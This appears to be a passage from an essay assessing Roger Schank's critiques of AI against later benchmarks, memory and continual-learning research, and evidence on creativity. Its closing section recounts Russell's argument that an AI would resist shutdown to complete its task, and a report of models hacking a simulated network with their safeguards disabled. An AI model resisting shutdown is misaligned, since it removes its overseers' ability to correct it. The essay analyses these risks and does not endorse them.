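Schank published several tests that he thought no computer of the time could pass. In a blog post of November 30, 2015, he asked what the proverb "a pig with two masters will soon starve" means. He thought the listener first wonders why the pig would starve, then who feeds it, and realizes that each master might leave the feeding to the other. Then the listener wonders why anyone is talking about pigs, remembers having two bosses, and understands the proverb. Schank used proverbs in job interviews and found that many adults couldn't explain them.

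Schank ends the post with the joke "You can lead a horse to water but a pencil must be led" and challenges Watson to explain why it is funny. The joke depends on "led" sounding like the "lead" in a pencil.

A year later, in *Learning about AI by watching Family Feud*, Schank used questions from the game show, which scores answers by how many of 100 surveyed people gave them. He reported that 5% of those surveyed would hide a body or a lover's head in the freezer, 8% would hide drugs and 4% would hide jewelry. He granted that Google could find the jewelry answer, since people write about hiding valuables. Another question was about what women in a nursing home might do if a male stripper performed. One answer was "make it rain", meaning to throw money, which Schank's wife had to explain to him.

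In September 2017 FinTech Futures published his ten questions, which he said any person could easily answer and "no computer can answer well":

| Question, shortened | What Schank thought it takes |
|---|---|
| What would you first ask Bob Dylan? | Curiosity |
| You invite a friend to dinner, but he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, will he use a knife and fork, and why won't he change his plans? | Knowledge of daily life |
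| I may drive from Florida to New York next week. What do you think? | A model of the person asking |
| Who do you love more: your parents, your spouse or your dog? | Some idea of why anyone would ask |
| My friend's son wants to leave school and learn car repair. What did I advise? | Knowing Schank's views |
| Can Watson help me make smarter decisions? | Goals and foresight, if it is to make the decision itself |
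| You want to write a novel and meet Stephen King. What do you ask? | Understanding what he says about writing |
| Is there anything else I need to know? | Knowing who is asking |
| How can I grow my business? | Past cases to draw advice from |
| Does what I am writing make sense? | Beliefs of one's own to compare it with |

The pizza question tests knowledge most directly, because the friend says nothing about eating or cutlery. Answering it requires knowing that people who order food intend to eat it, that they usually eat pizza with their hands, and that they don't like to waste food. Schank's group used to write facts like these into programs.

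The best reason to doubt that a program can learn such facts from text is that people seldom state them, because everyone knows them. But people constantly write things that depend on them. The sentence "I'd just ordered a pizza, so I told her maybe tomorrow" states none of Schank's rules, yet a program will predict its ending better if it has learned something like them.

Some of the other questions are poor tests. No stranger could say whether the drive to New York is a good idea, and Schank admitted that this question is hard to answer without knowing the person. He was sure that no AI could guess his advice about the friend's son. But he had written for years that children should follow their own interests instead of a fixed curriculum, so a program trained on his blog would have a good chance of guessing it.

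Asking a current model these exact questions would prove little, because Schank published his explanations with them and the model's training text may include both. A fair test would use new questions of the same kind.

### Results on similar tests

Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) built such a test, *ProtoQA*, from the game show *Family Feud*. They collected 9,762 questions from fan websites for training. For testing, they altered old questions enough to change the answers, put each new one to 100 people and grouped the replies. Asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 of the 100 mentioned washing and 30 mentioned breakfast. A program earned points according to how many people had given its answer.

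With one guess per question, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, got 6.2% of the available points. After training on the old questions it got 36.4%, while people got 78.4%. The human score comes from pooling the replies of 30 people, so one contestant would probably have scored lower. One question asked for something around the house that people often replace. People answered light bulbs, while the trained GPT-2's answer was dishes. Boratko and colleagues attributed this error to how rarely people write about changing light bulbs. The model did better on a question about what a monk probably would not own, where its answers were "weapon", "sword", "car" and "cell phone".

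Schank wrote in his *Family Feud* post that nobody in AI thought about this sort of thing anymore. But Henry Lieberman, who explained Watson's error about the gymnast, had published a web game in the *Family Feud* format in 2007 to collect common knowledge about people's goals.

Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, made the test harder. They took sentences about daily life, such as one about putting cheese on a pizza, and asked for an unstated detail like the purpose, the tool or the time of day. A model had to match both the answers people gave and how often they gave each kind. People did far better than strong language models of the time. But the test is closer to predicting survey results than to understanding a remark, and no one person could pass it. The models tested are also more than two years old.

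John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, devised the story-understanding test closest to Schank's own work. In 1976 he wrote questions that a program should be able to answer about a newspaper report of robbers who pushed a furniture salesman, Mr. Hug, down an elevator shaft. He expected the program to need a parser, a store of facts from the story, general knowledge about the world and a problem solver. GPT-3 had none of these as separate parts. Summers-Stay and colleagues tested six versions of it. The best answered 21 of 25 questions correctly, though the researchers considered some of the grading arguable, and the smallest answered 12 or 13.

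They then wrote more questions of their own. When asked why Mr. Hug gave the robbers $1,200, the model answered that he was afraid they would kill him. It also explained what a freight elevator has to do with freight, and it passed a small test of metaphor by explaining what "pinned" means in the story. It did badly on arithmetic and some counterfactual questions. It answered that the elevator car would have crushed Mr. Hug if he had been on the second floor. It also answered that a downtown Brooklyn store might sell "Brooklyn".

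GPT-3 looked much worse in August 2020, when the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had Summers-Stay run 157 trials. In one, somebody pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen hard cases and thrown out those that a game running on GPT-3 had already handled well. The trials are good evidence that fluent text could hide gaps in 2020, but weak evidence about models six years later.

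A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone can't settle it. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, not much better than guessing. In 2020, GPT-3 got about 90% on Winograd schemas.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tried something similar with "they", which can mean one person or several. A human came first, followed by several language models and then the other 72 people. OpenAI's GPT-5, by then an old model, scored between about 90% and 93% depending on how much context it got. No person did the whole set, and the models did somewhat worse on the part the winner did. The best person may therefore still be better than these models, though they did better than most people.

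There is less evidence about the pencil joke. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had candidates for a line's last word, such as "rabbit" and "habit", active before it began that line. The model had therefore learned something about how words sound, which the pun requires, but this does not show that it would get the joke.

### Thirty seconds with a chatbot

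Schank once judged the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Alan Turing's proposal, in which machines try to pass for people in conversation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Edge, Schank (2014) called the entries stupid and wrote that it took "maybe 30 seconds" to tell the human from the computer. He also wrote that his readers would never have a household robot capable of deep, meaningful conversation.

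Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful version of the test at the University of California San Diego. Each judge chatted with a person and a program and had to say which was the person. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. If judges could not tell a program from a person, they would choose it 50% of the time, so they found GPT-4.5 more convincing as a human than the actual people.

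Both programs had instructions to play a particular sort of person, and they did much worse without them. The judges were students and online workers, and Schank, with 50 years in the field, might have asked better questions. But he could no longer have counted on spotting a program in 30 seconds. The result is weaker evidence about understanding, because a program can pass by sounding casual, and a very knowledgeable one may fail because it knows too much.

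### Whether right answers show understanding

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this idea in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) with the word "tickle", which people connect to a sensation but a language model can connect only to other words. In a 2022 survey they cite, 51% of 480 language researchers thought a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% did not.

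The argument that meaning requires sensation does not help Schank, because it applies to his scripts as well as to language models. His programs had no experience of eating, and INGEST was a symbol connected to other symbols. Many newer models also train on images and sound, which weakens the argument against them but does not settle whether text alone is enough.

A more practical worry is that models get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a program had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. Google's BERT did almost as well as people, but researchers noticed that words such as "not" pointed to the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that very large models may be able to find such clues in any test.

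That may be true, but then no test score could ever count in a model's favor, and it is unclear what would. They themselves ask whether the correlations should still be called "spurious" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. New questions make it less likely that a model is repeating memorized answers, and tracing can help reveal hidden shortcuts. In the Dallas example, tracing found both a shortcut and genuine reasoning, so a model can use the two together.

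Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* (2025) examines a different weakness, that a model may be able to explain an idea but not use it. The benchmark covers 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model has to define each concept, recognize examples, produce new ones and edit a text so that it does or doesn't fit the concept. One item concerns the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they made themselves. The model has to add a line of dialogue to a blog post that makes clear that the effect is absent.

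Asking a model to use an idea is a better test than asking it for a definition, and Schank would probably have liked the principle. He told companies to measure what their employees could do and stop testing them on facts, because he thought people often learned to repeat things they couldn't use. But if people can define ideas they can't use, the same gap in a model is no sign that it lacks a mind. The model may only have learned the idea badly, as a student might.

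In 1975 Schank defined understanding as fitting new information into an already organized view of the world, a definition that is easier to apply than most. GPT-3 met part of it when it added Mr. Hug's fear to a report that didn't say why he handed over the money. It did less well on the requirement that the view be organized. Summers-Stay and colleagues noted that it had no mechanism to keep its answers consistent, so it could contradict itself from one question to the next.

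## Whether a system needs memory and goals of its own

Schank thought that an organized view of the world should change whenever something new goes into it. In *Learning about AI by watching Family Feud*, he traced this belief to a demonstration at his Yale laboratory for visitors from his sponsor, DARPA. His group's program read stories from the UPI news wire, summarized them and answered questions about them. To be safe, the group demonstrated it on stories it had already handled well.

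The visitors were impressed, but Schank became upset. One story was about an earthquake in Iran, and he knew the program had read it many times. He wrote that it should have responded, "Enough with the earthquake in Iran story. Or is ..." It should also have remarked on how many earthquakes Iran had been having. It did neither, because it had learned nothing from the story.

Schank said he began moving into research on learning at that moment. In his academic writing he starts instead from the experiments in which people confused stories about dentists with stories about doctors, and he may well have had both reasons. In October 2016 he turned the lesson into a rule that a system isn't an AI unless it changes as a result of every interaction.

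This definition is both too strict and too loose. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. On the other hand, a program that saves a copy of every conversation changes each time, and nobody would call it intelligent for that. Schank clearly wanted more than storage. He thought his program should have recognized a story it had already read, distinguished a repeat from a new event of the same kind, and noticed a pattern across several events.

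### What changes when people use a language model

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the time between a provider's updates at weeks to months. A model could read the Iran story in a thousand separate conversations between updates without any change to its weights.

Within one conversation, the model can do much better, because everything in the context window affects what it predicts next. If it gets the same story twice, it can point out the repetition. It can also pick up a new expression, as Schank did when his wife explained "make it rain". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it used the invented word sensibly in a sentence. But the model loses this information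 when the conversation ends.

Engineers get around the problem by storing notes outside the model. A program saves text from earlier sessions and turns each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with a new request, finds the notes whose numbers are closest, and copies them into the context window. The model could then recognize the Iran story a week later, if the program had saved something about it and the search found it.

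*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move in this direction. Researchers used to treat learning after training almost entirely as changing a model's weights. Now they also give agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) memories and collections of skills that grow with use.

IBM sells one of these memories as part of its watsonx Orchestrate product. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each task, the software extracts one to three short lessons from the record of the agent's actions. It merges these into a smaller set of guidelines and gives them to the agent on later tasks. With all 191 guidelines, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more of the tasks on a standard test. Schank had argued that people learn when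 their expectations fail, and IBM's agents now learn partly from their own mistakes, although their weights never change.

An agent also needs a way to tell whether it succeeded. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this kind relied on another language model or on separate test questions to judge success. A wrong judgment can put a wrong lesson into memory, and the agent may then repeat the mistake with more confidence.

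### The trouble with changing the weights

The most direct way to satisfy Schank's rule would be to train the model a little after every interaction. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many purposes, so an update that stores one fact can damage others.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a small model with 1.3 billion weights forgot as it learned new facts. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

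Their own method reduced the loss to 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. They replaced part of one layer with a pool of a million memory slots, of which the model consults only a few at a time. For each new fact, they changed only the 500 slots with the highest scores on this formula:

score = (uses of the slot on the new text ÷ uses of all slots on the new text) × log((*B* + 1) ÷ (*b* + 1))

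*B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and *b* is the number of those in which the model used the slot. If it used the slot in all 1,000, the logarithm is log 1, or zero, so training doesn't change the slot. If it used the slot in none, the logarithm is about 6.9. The formula comes from document search, where it picks out words that are frequent in one document and rare in others, so the kind of counting Schank criticized is useful for deciding where to put a memory.

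A thousand facts in a small model is a far smaller test than millions of daily conversations, and the method still causes some forgetting. The scores may also overstate forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite work in which a model that seemed to have lost knowledge had partly stopped applying it to the task, and could recover.

Letting every interaction change a system is also risky, because users can teach it bad behavior. In March 2016, seven months before Schank stated his rule, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist abuse. The risk is greater for a chatbot than for a person, who also learns bad things from others but doesn't talk to thousands of strangers at once.

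Current agents still gain little from experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested them on 120 tasks, which more than 50 specialists wrote to cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and supporting software cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, so these figures partly reflect how hard the work is. The improvement after agents got feedback and revised their work is a better measure of learning, and the median improvement was only 5.3 percentage points.

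### The return of case-based reasoning

Schank proposed case-based reasoning as a way to build a memory that learns, and his students used it in programs such as the recipe planner CHEF. Researchers have now revived it for language models. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) credits Schank as one of the method's sources and lists the steps in its cycle as retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

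*Memento*, an agent that researches questions on the web, works this way. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan and a second model to carry out the plans. After each question, the agent stores the task, the plan and whether it worked. When a new question arrives, it retrieves a few past cases and shows them to the planner. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with ordinary retrieval, in which a model typically searches a fixed collection of documents and has no way to keep adapting. They describe the agent's behavior with this equation:

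π(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σ μ(*c* | *s*, *M*) × *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with the memory *M*. It is the sum, over every stored case *c*, of the probability of retrieving *c* times the probability that the language model would take action *a* after seeing *c*. The language model, *p*, never changes. The agent learns because *M* grows and because μ, which selects the cases, can improve.

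Zhou and colleagues filled the memory with cases from four sets of questions and tested the agent on three other sets. The cases raised its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Showing the planner four cases worked best.

In a second, less encouraging experiment, the agent's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% over five rounds on a collection of research questions. But it rose from 78.7% to 84.5% without the case memory, so something other than remembered cases must explain most of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues note that the memory filled up quickly because they had only about 3,000 training questions.

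*Memento* also learns less from a failure than CHEF, which worked out why a dish had gone wrong. *Memento* records only that a plan failed. The language model may work out the cause when it reads the case, but the design doesn't require it to.

Kristian Hammond, who wrote CHEF, expected a revival of this sort. He told Lohr in 2023 that language models "need to be steered" and that they were the "partner technology" that could make Schank's work real. As Schank's former student, Hammond was not neutral, but CHEF provides a good argument for his view, because a language model already has the kind of cooking knowledge that he had to write into the program by hand.

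Hammond was right about memory but less so about knowledge representation. *Memento* uses Schank's account of how people learn from experience, but not his account of how they represent meaning. It stores its cases as ordinary text, with numbers used to retrieve them, and has no list of primitive acts.

### Goals, boredom and original ideas

Schank also wrote, in *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, that reasoning requires goals and plans and that "a point of view helps too". He asked what Watson's view of ISIS was. He admitted that dogs don't have one either, but said a dog at least knows how to get his attention. He told Faggella that people should ask whether a machine has a new point of view, can argue interestingly, and has something it wants to teach.

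A language model can give an opinion about ISIS on request, and can usually argue for a different one if asked, so having something to say is too easy a test. A harder test would be whether the model changes its view when the user offers good arguments against it, but not when the arguments are bad.

In *Boredom spurs creativity* (2016), a post mostly about teenagers and their phones, Schank wrote that people get original ideas when they are bored and their minds wander, for instance in the bath. He argued that Watson and "deep learning" machines are never bored, because they have no goals that they could be kept from pursuing, and so will have no original ideas.

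Schank thought a computer could "of course" be creative in principle if it tried to explain something, considered hypotheses, imagined alternatives and then invented its own explanation. But he thought it would first have to be annoyed by the way things were.

The word "goal" can mean several things. Training gives a language model an objective, such as predicting the next word or getting a high score, which shapes its behavior. A user gives it a task, such as fixing a program, and it may set itself smaller goals, such as finding the line that causes the error. A goal of its own would be something it kept pursuing without being assigned it, and perhaps gave up other things for. The goal would still be its own if it came from training, since people get theirs from evolution and upbringing.

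Schank's own programs had no wants of their own. CHEF got its goals from whoever asked for a dish, and the planning tool he announced in 2017 would have taken its goals from the user. His practice therefore supports the claim that reasoning needs goals, but not the stronger claim that a system must have its own wants to reason.

Language models can now pursue goals that people give them through long tasks. The research group METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work, and calls this the system's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Finishing a task of that length requires making plans and changing them when they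 fail. But METR chose the tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a system would find something worth doing if left alone.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best evidence against the argument from boredom. The conjecture had been a central open problem in theoretical computer science since 2002. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof, along with a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

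Schank said that machines like these would have no original ideas at all, but a new construction that specialists had missed is an original idea. In Schank's defense, people posed the problem and cared about the answer. That is a real limit, because deciding which question to ask is a large part of creative work.

He gets more support from tests on ordinary research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the models did any of the tasks to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

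The two results are compatible. A proof either works or fails, so a system can throw out bad attempts and keep going. A research report has no such check, so the model itself has to judge whether a draft is good enough. Schank was therefore partly right when he wrote about being annoyed by a state of affairs. But the missing ability seems to be good judgment about one's own work, and models might acquire that through training without ever being bored.

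Hatalis and colleagues propose an engineering version of curiosity. Their agent would look for areas where it has few cases or keeps failing, and seek information about them. It would also compare what happened with what it expected, and set itself a new goal when the two differed. An earlier program that chose goals this way did better in a strategy game than programs that only revised their plans. Schank might fairly have asked whether such an agent was curious or just followed instructions to behave as if it were, though the answer may not affect the quality of its ideas.

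### Whether a machine without understanding can be dangerous

Schank's low opinion of AI also led him to conclude that people had no reason to fear it. In his 2015 essay for Edge, he wrote that fast statistical computing "is not frightening because the computer really has no idea what it is doing." He argued that robot servants would not form a union, because computers don't have human needs, and that nobody could build anything people should be frightened of. In May 2016 he added that there was nothing to fear from AI because hardly anyone was working on it anymore.

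Schank was responding to films and newspaper stories about robots that want to take over, and his argument about needs is somewhat persuasive against those. But a system with "no idea what it is doing" could still be frightening, since a chess program beats people without knowing that it is playing a game.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger from a machine depends on how competently it pursues its objective. Suppose someone examines a program and predicts that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, just as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to defeat its opponent. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction.

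Russell also answered the argument about needs. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. If it can work out what would get in the way of its task, it could resist people without fearing death or having any human needs, though designers may find ways to prevent this.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The conditions favored the models, because their safeguards were turned off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Still, this is skilled work that could do serious harm outside a test.

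The testers set the models' goal, and a criminal could do the same. The models would not need to want anything or to know, in Schank's sense, what they were doing.

A lack of understanding can make a machine more dangerous. FRUMP's false report of an earthquake after the Pope's death was funny in a laboratory, but an automatic weapon that misread a situation as badly could start a war.
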